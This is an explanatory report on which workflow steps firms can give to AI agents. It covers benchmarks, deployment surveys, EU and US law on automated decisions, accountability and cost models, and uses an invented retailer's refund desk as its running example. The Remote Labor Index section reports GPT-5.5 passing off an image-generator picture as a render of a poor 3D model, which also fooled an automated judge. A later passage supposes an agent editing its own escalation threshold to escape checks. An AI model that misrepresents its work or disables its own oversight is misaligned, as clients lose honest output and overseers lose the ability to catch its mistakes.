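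Agents do much worse when the rules are scattered. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 97 tasks in a simulated bank with 698 documents. The average task requires 9.5 tool calls and information from about 19 documents, and the agent has to discover some of the tools by reading about them. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the bank to freeze a card, but the rules for that card and its recent transactions require the agent to cancel it. In March 2026 the best performer, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5 per cent of the tasks, and no agent completed more than 13.4 per cent in every one of four attempts. Finding the right documents was only part of the difficulty, since the best model still completed only 39.7 per cent of the tasks when it was given them.

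Those scores have since doubled. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a continually updated ranking from a company that tests AI models, puts Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3 per cent, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. If every task took 9.5 tool uses and mistakes were independent, that score would correspond to about 93 per cent accuracy on each use. The conversion is rough, since tasks need between 1 and 33 tool uses. Even so, it shows how an agent that is usually right at each step can fail about half its tasks.

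The refund desk, with its short policy, is closer to the retail test than to the bank test. But all these tests leave out the desk's hardest step, which is deciding whether a customer is lying about a cracked lamp. Yao and colleagues wrote each task so that the policy and the customer's wishes allowed only one correct outcome, which let a program grade it. A high score is evidence that an agent can follow a returns policy. To find out more, the retailer would need to use its own settled and mishandled claims.

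### Tests of professional work

Agents score lower on tests that use larger projects. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The Decoder, a technology news site, puts their combined value at $144,000. A typical project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. Human judges compare the agent's work on each project with the professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it.

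When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent reached that standard on 2.5 per cent of the projects. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5. Part of this gain came from changes the testers made to the set-up. They gave the agents professional software, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for each of the other two models.

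The critic improved the work, but a similar attempt to replace the human judges failed. The testers tuned an automated judge until it agreed with people about older models. It then accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a poor 3D model with an attractive picture that was supposed to show the 3D model but came from an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this. An AI model that checks another's reading of a damage claim would likewise have to open the photographs.

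In the index, agents' success rate did not fall as the human working time rose, although it should have if every extra hour of work added another chance of failure. Agents still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they finished some coding that would take a person hours. Whether a model has the necessary skill seems to matter more here than the length of the job. The time a clerk spends on a step is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent can do it.

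Hong and colleagues gave leading models some of Epoch's own regular work, including data analysis, graphic design and research planning. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined work than on tasks that called for judgement. An agent that falls short on a whole job can still do one of its steps well. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart at the first try, so that task was dropped from the test as too easy, and Epoch now partly automates it.

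Most kinds of work have no such test. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 public tests of agents to American occupations, leaving out tests that models have already mastered. Only 208 of 923 occupations had a task with at least five test questions, including 21 of 51 in office and administrative work and 6 of 22 in sales. Mercor sells evaluation work, so it gains from pointing out these gaps. Even so, a firm choosing steps for an agent will often find no published score for work like its own.

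### What firms have let agents do

Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 agents, 14 in full use and 6 in pilots. They also surveyed 306 people who build agents and analysed the 86 responses that described a system in use or in a pilot.

Most of these agents had little autonomy. In the survey, 68 per cent ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 per cent ran fewer than five. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 used structured workflows. The insurance agent, for example, always looked up the patient's cover, reviewed the medical need and then identified risks. It had some freedom within each of these tasks but could not change their order. Only one team let its agent explore without such limits, and only in a sandbox with strict automatic tests.

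One reason for this caution is that errors compound. An agent that is 98 per cent accurate on each step gets through five steps without a mistake 90 per cent of the time, and through ten steps 82 per cent of the time. A person who checks the work after five steps instead of ten has fewer mistakes to find and less to undo. The teams themselves said they limited the number of steps because the problems were complex, the agents' plans were unpredictable and speed was needed.

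People also did most of the checking. Human review was part of the evaluation for 74 per cent of the surveyed systems, and 52 per cent used a language model as a judge, often alongside people. Three-quarters of the interviewed teams had no fixed set of test cases with known answers, and relied on user feedback or on comparing two versions in live use. Thirty-eight per cent of practitioners chose core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their main challenge. Some teams kept an old model running beside a new one because an upgrade had broken a process they had built around the old model's behaviour.

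The agents were still useful. Four in five practitioners said they had built theirs to raise productivity, and among those who had compared an agent with other software or with people, 83 per cent preferred the agent. About half of the systems served the firm's own employees, who could spot mistakes more easily than customers could. Two-thirds could take minutes or longer to respond, which leaves time for checks that a live telephone call would not.

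These percentages describe a particular group of firms. Pan and colleagues began with teams in their own professional network and found others from there, and they advertised the survey at events for agent developers and on social media. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and firms whose agents had failed had little reason to take part. Respondents could skip questions, so the figures on steps come from 60 systems and those on evaluation from only 31. The builders were also describing their own products. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

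The results are also a year old, and the interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Firms may have given agents more freedom since. More recent evidence comes from single organisations, such as Epoch with its charts and Microsoft's Azure business, where Malik's system moved repeated work from agents into fixed procedures. Both automated a narrow step after it had proved dependable. This fits the 2025 pattern, but these cases are little evidence of how common that pattern still is.

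### Work that can and cannot be checked

Agents score low on professional work, and it is unclear whether they will soon catch up there too. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where a test can establish success, and on open-ended ones. They were writing about whether AI can automate AI research, but the distinction also matters for any firm choosing which steps to give an agent.

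*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 were each given the central question of an unpublished research paper, six days and $3,000 worth of model use. The researchers who wrote the two original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and drawn conclusions that did not follow. When automated reviewers pointed out weaknesses, the agents added caveats and continued with the same approach. They stopped with more than half of the money unspent. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes.

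The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but the marks were so low that bias is unlikely to have changed the verdict. A bigger limitation is that testing two papers at one point in time can show that a gap exists, but not that it is growing. Showing growth would require repeating the same open-ended tasks as models improve, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to do.

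The Remote Labor Index already offers such a series, and it rose sixfold in under a year on work that only people could judge properly. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that succeeded at a long and untidy task, building a simple iPhone app and publishing it in Apple's store. It needed help once, after it lost track of where it had stored some login details. Neither result refutes Kapoor and colleagues, who also expect AI to keep improving quickly. Whether the gap is widening depends partly on how one measures it. The best airline score rose by more than 50 percentage points in about two years and the freelance score by 13 in eight months, but the freelance score grew by a much larger factor. There is good evidence of a gap in late 2026, but only thin evidence that it is growing.

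For the retailer, the current size of the gap matters more than how it is changing, and the retailer can make some of its own work safer to give to an agent. "Is this customer honest?" is an open-ended question whose answer nobody can easily check. An agent could instead answer narrower questions: whether the photographs show the lamp that the customer ordered, whether the crack is visible in both, and whether the message describes the same damage. A clerk can verify each answer in seconds. Somebody still has to decide what to conclude when the answers conflict.

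## Which decisions should stay with people?

A firm may have good reason to give a step to a person even if an agent could do it well. People often say "a human should decide" in such cases, but they can say it for six different reasons, and only some of these weaken as models improve.

| Ground for a human-only step | How to test it | Do better models weaken it? |
|---|---|---|
| The law requires a person | Find the rule and check that it covers this decision | No, only a change in the law does |
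| Somebody must be answerable | Ask whether that person has the facts, time and power to decide differently | No |
| The decision sets goals or policy | Ask whether it changes how the firm will treat later cases | No, though models may give better advice |
| Only a person can get the facts or be present | Ask whether a form, a camera or a database connection would do instead | Partly, though access often matters more than skill |
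| Mistakes are grave, irreversible and hard to detect | Describe the worst plausible mistake and work out who would notice it | Partly, because mistakes become rarer but no less grave |
| The people affected want a person | Ask them, and ask why | Partly, because distrust may fade but a wish for human contact may not |

If the law requires a person to make a decision, that alone is enough to keep it with a person. The firm has to weigh any other reasons against the cost and delay of using a person, and it can sometimes change the process so that a reason no longer applies.

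### What the law requires

The European Union's main rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

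The rule is stricter for sensitive data, such as health information. Even where an exception applies, a firm may base an automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and it must have suitable safeguards.

It is unclear whether refusing a refund for a lamp is significant enough to count. The sum is small, but a customer with a legal right to the money could argue that the refusal has a legal effect. The retailer can largely avoid this argument by giving every customer the agent refuses an easy way to reach a clerk who can reverse the decision.

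A clerk's signature may not exempt a decision from Article 22 of the GDPR. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes processing as automated when it happens "without human intervention". But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that an automatically produced credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a retailer whose clerks nearly always accept the agent's recommendation.

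More accurate models do not make the rule obsolete. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a guide by the lawyer Thomas Helbing, connects it with human dignity and the idea that nobody should become the mere object of a machine's decision. Legislators could still change the rule. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed GDPR reforms that included a change to Article 22. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights group EDRi. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks on a final text could begin once the European Parliament had settled its own position.

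The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those for screening job applicants or scoring credit. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay alert to the tendency to rely on it too much, overrule it and stop the system. These rules don't require a person to decide each case. Article 14 comes closest to that for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

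These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A private firm's system that is already in service by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Deciding refunds is not on the list of high-risk uses, but emotion recognition is, so the retailer could come under the Act if it had an agent judge callers' honesty from their voices.

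Some American rules require a qualified person to make certain decisions. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars software from refusing, delaying or changing care on the ground that it is medically unnecessary. A licensed physician or another competent health professional must make that judgement. If the insurer in the earlier example, whose code approved or denied a weight-loss drug, were in California, it would need a clinician to decide any refusal on medical grounds.

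A retailer could copy this pattern voluntarily by letting an agent accept claims but leaving every refusal to a clerk. That would protect honest customers from the agent's mistakes but do nothing about false claims.

### Who answers for the result

American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft and the "final authority" on its operation. This wording has stayed the same for decades, although autopilots now do most of the flying. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that control has spread across pilots, designers and software but responsibility has not. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

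Her main examples are two accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from a different tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and headlines blamed the accident on human error.

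On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he needed to lower it. The wings met the air at such a steep angle that the computer rejected the reading as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. All 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them.

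Blame does not always fall this way. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s, and the manufacturer took the blame rather than the technicians. Elish points out that investigators had months to trace the software fault before the public heard about it, and that the technicians had no way to see the malfunction. Her cases show how blame can be misplaced but not how often, and they concern public perceptions of blame more than legal liability. She does not oppose automation, which she credits with making air travel much safer.

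An office can create a crumple zone even without an accident. Suppose a refund clerk must approve a payment every thirty seconds and sees only the agent's summary. If a claim is false, the file will show that the clerk approved it, although the clerk had no real chance to discover the fraud. The retailer can name a person who made the decision, but the clerk's approval gives it almost no protection against mistakes.

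The usual reply is to give the clerk real control, which means providing the original message and photographs, enough time to review them, and the authority to overrule the agent without having to justify it every time. The IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* explains that the AI Act similarly requires employers to give the people who oversee high-risk systems enough training, authority and support.

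A firm can also hold a manager responsible for an agent's decisions. The manager who chose the agent, set its limits and decided how many claims the clerks would check has far more influence over the number of wrong payments than any clerk does. If that manager answers for the results, the agent can decide individual claims and somebody is still responsible for them. Needing someone to be responsible is therefore a weak reason to reserve a step for people when it involves thousands of small, similar decisions. It is a stronger reason when the firm owes somebody an explanation from a person who considered their case, as when it dismisses an employee. Better models would not change either point, because a model cannot pay damages or lose a licence.

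### Goals, facts and grave mistakes

People should make the decisions that set the standards for other decisions in the process. For example, the retailer has to decide whether to extend the 30-day limit at Christmas, and how many false claims it will tolerate to avoid insulting honest customers. An agent can estimate what each choice would cost, but it can't work out from the records how much the owners' reputation should matter compared with this year's profit, because that is for the owners to decide.

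The same applies to the rules on when the agent must hand over a case. An agent that could change its own escalation threshold could remove the check on its mistakes, perhaps for a reason that seems sensible, such as a long queue of cases. People should therefore set the threshold, and the retailer should store it where the agent can't edit it. People can still let software adjust the threshold within fixed limits.

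A step may also need a person because only a person can obtain the facts. For example, somebody has to hold a returned lamp to notice that it smells of burnt plastic. But many steps that seem to need human knowledge need it only because the records are poor. A clerk may know that a flood at the courier's depot damaged last week's parcels only because a colleague mentioned it. Once somebody enters the flood in the database, the agent has the same information, and the step no longer needs a clerk for this reason.

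A firm is justified in reserving a decision for people when a mistake would have all three of these properties: it is serious, irreversible and hard to detect. If the firm can remove one of them, for instance by delaying payments for a day so it can still cancel them, it may not need a person to make the decision.

If all three properties remain, better models help less than one might expect, because a firm cannot easily prove that an agent is good enough. Suppose the firm wants to be 95 per cent confident that the agent makes a certain mistake in fewer than one case in 1,000. The agent would have to handle about 3,000 independent cases with known answers without making that mistake. (An agent with an error rate of one in 1,000 would have about a 5 per cent chance of doing so, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.) A firm that sees ten such cases a month would take 25 years to collect them. Old records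 and invented cases can shorten the wait, but only if they resemble the cases the agent will handle.

### What workers and customers want

The most detailed evidence on which work people want to keep comes from a Stanford University survey, *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025). It covered 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. After a short recorded interview about their work, the workers rated 844 tasks that people do on a computer, each rating only familiar tasks from their own occupation. They also considered whether they enjoyed each task and feared for their jobs. Separately, 52 AI specialists judged what agents could do at the time.

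The survey measured the human share of a task on the Human Agency Scale:

| Level | Role of the person |
|---|---|
| H1 | None, because the agent does the whole task |
| H2 | Gives a little input so that the agent does its best work |
| H3 | Works as an equal partner, and the two do better together than either alone |
| H4 | Supplies input without which the agent cannot complete the task |
| H5 | Stays involved throughout, because the agent cannot function otherwise |

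A higher level is not necessarily better. The scale describes how much a task needs a person, not who makes the final decision. A clerk and an agent could work as equal partners on a damage claim while the clerk alone decides whether to pay.

Workers were fairly open to automation when Shao and colleagues asked them to rate, on a five-point scale, how much they wanted AI to do a task completely. The average rating was above the midpoint for 46.1 per cent of tasks. Workers who were at least moderately in favour most often wanted to free time for more valuable work. Few tasks had very high or very low averages, with about 7 per cent scoring 4 or more and 6 per cent scoring 2 or less. These averages hide disagreement among workers, and attitudes also varied by field. In arts, design and media, only 17.1 per cent of tasks scored above the midpoint.

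Workers most often chose equal partnership (H3) in 47 of the 104 occupations. Workers picked the same level as the AI specialists for 26.9 per cent of the tasks and a higher one for 47.5 per cent. Editing was the only occupation in which workers mostly chose H5. The specialists gave that level mostly to mathematicians and aerospace engineers, but that was in early 2025, and AI has since become far better at mathematics.

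The question asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", but the paper treats their answers as how much human involvement they want. A worker could answer H4 because she doubted the agent's ability rather than because she wanted to keep the work. So part of the gap between workers and specialists may be a disagreement about what AI could do in 2025, which better models would settle.

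The recorded interviews help to separate these motives. When asked how they imagined using AI in their daily work, 28 per cent of participants voiced fears or other negative feelings. Of these participants, 45 per cent did not trust AI's accuracy or ability, 23 per cent feared losing their jobs, and 16.3 per cent missed human qualities such as a personal touch or creative control. More reliable AI would address the most common complaint, but it would not satisfy the wish for a personal touch and could worsen the fear of losing a job.

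The survey has other limits. It recruited participants through two online work platforms and LinkedIn, and some may have known little about what agents could do or worried about how an employer would use their answers. Above all, it covered only the people who do the work, not those affected by it. For example, a clerk may be glad to give an agent a task that customers want a person to do.

There is less evidence about customers. Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that patients often value emotional support from doctors and nurses even where an AI system could diagnose as well or better. They also cite research in which people were comfortable with full automation if mistakes would be minor and easy to correct. On that view, most refund customers would accept a quick automatic answer. The retailer could test this by offering customers a choice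 between an immediate automatic decision and a clerk's decision the next day, and counting how many choose to wait.

### People make mistakes too

One objection to reserving decisions for people is that people are unreliable. Two clerks can reach different conclusions about the same complaint, and the same clerk may be stricter when busy. If an agent makes fewer mistakes on the same cases, giving the decision to a clerk makes the service worse.

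Adding a person as a safeguard can also make results worse. A 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and others, cited by Afroogh and colleagues, covered 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Working with AI improved people's results by 0.46 standard deviations when they were better on their own, but adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 when the AI was better. Combining the two hurt performance on decisions and improved it on tasks that involved creating something.

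This is a good argument against keeping a person merely because people seem more trustworthy. A firm that gives accuracy as its reason for using a clerk should test its clerks and the agent on the same settled cases. If the agent is more accurate, accuracy is no longer a reason to use a clerk. The argument does not apply where the law requires a person, and it cannot be used to choose the firm's goals.

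Average performance can also be a poor guide when a few mistakes matter far more than the rest. Afroogh and colleagues think it may still be worth involving people in high-risk work when AI is better on average, because they may prevent rare but very damaging errors. An agent with a blind spot can also repeat the same mistake across all 10,000 requests in a month, whereas clerks with different habits tend to make different mistakes. The agent's mistake is easier to correct once somebody finds it, but by then it may have done much more damage.

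Afroogh and colleagues go further and argue that nothing justifies leaving AI out of a task completely, since that would waste a useful resource. A medical study they describe concluded that AI should screen low-risk patients and give a second opinion on high-risk ones. But for patients in between, where uncertainty was greatest, leaving AI out sometimes gave better results. The paper's advice fits better where AI supplies facts than where it suggests a decision. For example, a clerk can decide a claim alone and still use software to find the order.

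### The injury claim at the refund desk

Suppose a customer writes that the cracked lamp gave her daughter an electric shock. In the mixed design, code sends the case to a clerk as soon as the model flags an injury. The reasons for involving a person are much stronger here than in an ordinary damage claim.

If the retailer sells in the EU, the law comes close to settling whether a person should make the decision. The message contains health information, so an automated decision based on it could need the family's explicit consent if that decision had legal or similarly significant effects. The AI Act's rules on oversight would not apply, because handling complaints is not a high-risk use.

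The possible consequences are a good reason for using a person at every step. If the lamp has a wiring fault, other people could be hurt. Nobody can undo a serious injury, and the retailer might never connect it with the lamp. An agent that treated the message as an ordinary breakage could refund the price and close the case without alerting anyone to the danger. The retailer also needs facts that are not in its records, so somebody has to phone the family, arrange to collect the lamp and ask an engineer to examine it.

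Whether to stop selling the lamp is a policy decision, because it affects everybody who owns one or might buy one. A refund clerk probably has no power to make it. If the clerk is the only person named in the file, the retailer has made the clerk a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for what they had little control over. The clerk should look after the customer, and a named manager with the authority to withdraw the lamp should decide whether to do so. The family may well prefer to talk to a person, but the retailer should involve one even if they don't.

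Software and models can still do part of the work. Code can find the order and block the standard reply, which would be offensive here. A model can search past messages for other customers who mentioned shocks, sparks or a burning smell from the same lamp, and find a pattern that no single clerk would have seen.

When a customer claims for an ordinary cracked lamp, the retailer has already set the policy, the sum is small, and the customer can contest a refusal. A wrongly paid claim is hard to detect but not serious. None of the grounds requires a clerk to decide every such claim, as long as customers refused by the agent can reach one. The retailer can choose between the clerk and the agent by comparing their accuracy and cost.

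## How do the costs of software, agents and people compare?

A clerk's wage or the price of running a model is only part of what a step costs. The firm also pays to set the step up, check the results and make good the mistakes:

full cost per case = (set-up cost ÷ number of cases) + running cost + checking cost + (error rate × L)

L is the error cost, the average loss from one wrong decision. With damage claims, the business loses the refund if it pays a false claim, and may lose an honest customer's future orders if it refuses a valid one.

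At the invented refund desk, L is $60. A clerk costs $6 a claim and is right 97 per cent of the time, and an agent costs $0.40 a claim and is right 92 per cent of the time.

| | Clerk | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost | $6.00 | $0.40 |
| Error rate × L | 3% × $60 = $1.80 | 8% × $60 = $4.80 |
| Cost per claim, before set-up and checking | $7.80 | $5.20 |

The agent is cheaper even though it makes 50 more mistakes per 1,000 claims. Those mistakes account for most of its cost. One percentage point of accuracy is worth 60 cents a claim, which is more than the agent's running cost, so the retailer would lose money by switching to a free model that was one point less accurate.

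When L is $112, the clerk and the agent cost the same, and above that the clerk is cheaper. A shop that sells both lamps and sofas might therefore give the lamp claims to an agent and the sofa claims to a clerk. The calculation assumes that a mistake costs the same whoever makes it. If fraudsters discover a story that the agent always accepts, its mistakes could cost more than the clerk's.

The agent's saving of $2.60 a claim doesn't include the cost of set-up and checking. If the retailer spent $26,000 on connecting and testing the agent, it would need 10,000 claims to recover the money. Having a clerk recheck one claim in twenty to measure the agent's accuracy would add an average of 30 cents a claim. If the agent sends only doubtful claims to a clerk, the combination may cost less than using either alone, depending on the escalation threshold.

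### When software pays for itself

Ordinary software costs a lot to write and very little to run, so its cost per case depends on volume. Suppose a program for the 30-day check costs $12,000 and lasts 24 months, which is $500 a month, and an agent does the same check for $0.40. The two cost the same at 1,250 checks a month ($500 divided by $0.40). With 10,000 requests a month, the desk would pay $500 for the software, or 5 cents a check, compared with $4,000 for the agent. A small shop with 300 requests a month would pay $120 for the agent, compared with $500 for the software.

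That comparison leaves out errors and upkeep, which can move the break-even point a long way in either direction.

| Assumption | Break-even volume per month |
|---|---|
| $12,000 over 24 months, no errors | 1,250 |
| The software also needs $200 of maintenance a month | 1,750 |
| The returns policy changes after 12 months and the retailer has to start again | 2,500 |
| The agent gets 1% of checks wrong, at $60 each | 500 |
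| A coding agent helps to write the program for $3,000 | About 310 |

The refund desk's volume is far above all of these. For a step with a few hundred cases a month, the retailer would need to estimate how long the rule will last before choosing.

### Why a firm cannot price steps one at a time

Suppose a clerk could do one step of a task for $1.50 and an agent could do it for $2.00, but the agent also does the steps before and after it. Using the clerk adds two handovers, one to the clerk and one back to the agent. The clerk has to open the case, work out what the agent has done, and record the decision in a form the agent can use. If each handover costs $1, using the clerk costs $3.50, compared with $2.00 for the agent.

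| Who does the middle step | The step | Extra handovers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | $1.50 | 2 × $1.00 | $3.50 |
| Agent | $2.00 | None | $2.00 |

The clerk would be cheaper only if a handover cost less than 25 cents. A screen that showed the clerk one question and the relevant photograph might bring the cost below that.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, built an economic model of this problem. A process in their model is a fixed sequence of steps, all of which are necessary. A worker can do a step by hand, or have an AI do it and check the result. The AI can also do several steps in a row, with the worker checking only the last one. They call this a chain. If the check fails, the AI tries the whole chain again until it succeeds. With q for the AI's success rate at each step, the average cost is:

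cost of a chain = worker's time per attempt ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

A longer chain fails more often but needs no extra checks. Their example has three steps, with costs in units of the worker's time.

| Step | By hand | Prompting the AI and checking it once | AI's success rate | Average cost with AI and a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
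| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately to minimize the worker's time, the worker does the first two and the AI does the third, which takes 35.4 units of the worker's time in total. Giving all three to the AI as a chain takes 15.6 units, because each attempt takes 4 units and about one in four succeeds (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9 ≈ 0.26). The AI therefore does the second step, even though it usually fails at it and the worker would spend much less time doing that step by hand if it were considered alone.

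The saving comes entirely from skipping the checks between steps. If the worker had to check each step, giving the AI all three would cost 42.4, more than the mixed arrangement. A chain is therefore safe only if the final check would expose a mistake in any earlier step. That is plausible for a computer program that has to pass a test, but much less so for a damage claim, because a clerk who reads a polite, accurate-looking reply cannot tell that the agent mistook a shadow for a crack.

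Demirer and colleagues also assume that failures are independent, so a retry can succeed, and that running the AI costs nothing beyond the worker's time. They point out that chains would still save money if each extra step added some checking cost, as long as that cost was less than the cost of handling the step separately.

The order of the steps also affects the cost. In another of the paper's examples, a process has two steps that suit AI and two that don't. If the two kinds alternate, doing everything by hand is cheapest, at 28 units. If the two suitable steps are next to each other, the AI can do both with one check, and the total falls to about 24. Burnham's *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs* reports a comparison between lecturers and tutors by Peyman Shahidi, who co-wrote the paper containing these examples. Their tasks are similar, but a lecturer prepares material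 in advance, which AI can do in one run, while a tutor constantly goes back and forth with the student.

A retailer can sometimes change the order of the steps in a task so that the agent isn't interrupted partway through. If only a clerk can phone the courier about a damaged parcel, for example, the clerk could make the call before the agent starts.

Better AI may also make little difference to costs until it makes a longer chain of steps worthwhile. In a two-step example from Demirer and colleagues, where AI quality runs from 0 to 1, the firm uses no AI below 0.5, gives AI the easier step between 0.5 and about 0.92, and gives it both steps above that. A firm that reconsiders only one step when a new model comes out could miss when the whole arrangement should change.

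Handing work from one person to another also has a cost. Demirer and colleagues give the example of a professor who wipes the board even though someone paid less could do it. Finding that person and explaining the task while the lecture waited would cost more than wiping the board. They expect handovers to cost least when the work has reached a self-contained result, such as a signed-off design. At the refund desk, it would be better to hand over once the form is complete and the photographs are attached than in the middle of a conversation.

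### Evidence for chains

Demirer and colleagues looked for these patterns in two sets of data. One covered 872 American occupations, whose tasks they put in order using a language model. The other covered 525 groups of business activities, such as procurement and after-sales service, that practitioners had recorded in sequence. They used Anthropic's 2025 classification of conversations with its model Claude to estimate which steps people already gave to AI.

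Steps done by AI tended to be next to each other. The average number of AI steps in a row was 1.45 in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes, both higher than in randomly shuffled versions of the same data. In the occupations, a step was roughly 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the step beside it did, after controls for the kind of work. Whether a step two places away involved AI made no clear difference.

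The evidence on whether the order of steps affects AI use is mixed. Business processes used less AI when the steps suited to AI were scattered than when they were together. The data on occupations showed no detectable effect, possibly because the order of tasks was estimated by a model rather than observed.

These are associations, as the paper acknowledges, and neighbouring steps may resemble each other in ways the controls missed. The conversations show what people asked a chatbot to do, which may differ from how firms organise their work. The results support the idea that AI use clusters, but they don't show how much a chain saves because none of the data measures money. The runs were barely longer than one step, which suggests that long chains were still rare when Anthropic collected the conversations.

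### When one weak task spoils the result

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. Economists use the term "O-ring" for work in which one bad part ruins the whole, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, traces the idea to a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer and gives the example of a cook who follows most, but not all, of the steps in a recipe.

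In Gans and Goldfarb's model, the quality of the result equals the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks, so when a machine takes one over, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better.

Suppose a clerk judges claims and writes replies, each with a quality of 0.90, so the combined quality is 0.81. An agent writes slightly worse replies, at 0.88. But if the agent takes over the replies, the clerk has more time to judge claims and does so at 0.97, which raises the combined quality to about 0.85. The clerk would still have scored higher than the agent in a comparison of replies alone.

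In the model, automating one task changes the value of automating the others, and firms may have to automate several tasks together to gain anything, even if machines improve gradually. Workers' income can also rise when a firm automates part of their job, because the tasks they keep become more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that forecasts which add up the risk to each task separately will overstate how many workers machines displace.

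This argument is theoretical and depends on workers using the freed time for their remaining tasks. A retailer that cuts the clerk's hours when the agent takes over the replies will save wages, but a business case that also includes better judgements on claims would count the same hours twice.

### What suppliers charge in 2026

A firm that buys a customer-service agent often pays for each resolved conversation, regardless of how much text the model processes. The software company Intercom, for example, charges $0.99 per outcome for its agent Fin, according to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. It charges at most once per conversation, although matching a sales prospect to the firm's criteria costs $9.99. One type of outcome is a resolution, in which the customer either confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Intercom removes the charge if the customer later returns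 to the same conversation for more help.

Prices at Zendesk, a competing company, started at $1.50 per resolution in April 2025 (Kirkpatrick, 2025, *Will Zendesk's Resolutions-Driven Strategy Resonate With Customers?*). *Zendesk AI Pricing Explained*, a blog post from another supplier, My AskAI, gives a price of $1.50 for customers who commit in advance and $2.00 for those who don't, after they have used their plan's allowance. According to the post, Zendesk charges only if the AI resolves the issue without a person, the case stays closed for 72 hours, and a language model classifies the issue as resolved by the AI.

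The rules on who pays when a person finishes the case are more complicated than the headline prices.

| What happens | Does the buyer pay for the AI? |
|---|---|
| The customer asks Fin for a person, or Fin detects frustration and escalates | No |
| A general escalation rule makes Fin hand over | No |
| Fin completes a set procedure that ends with a handover to a person | Yes, $0.99 |
| Fin answers, and a member of staff then joins although the customer has not asked for help | Yes, $0.99 |
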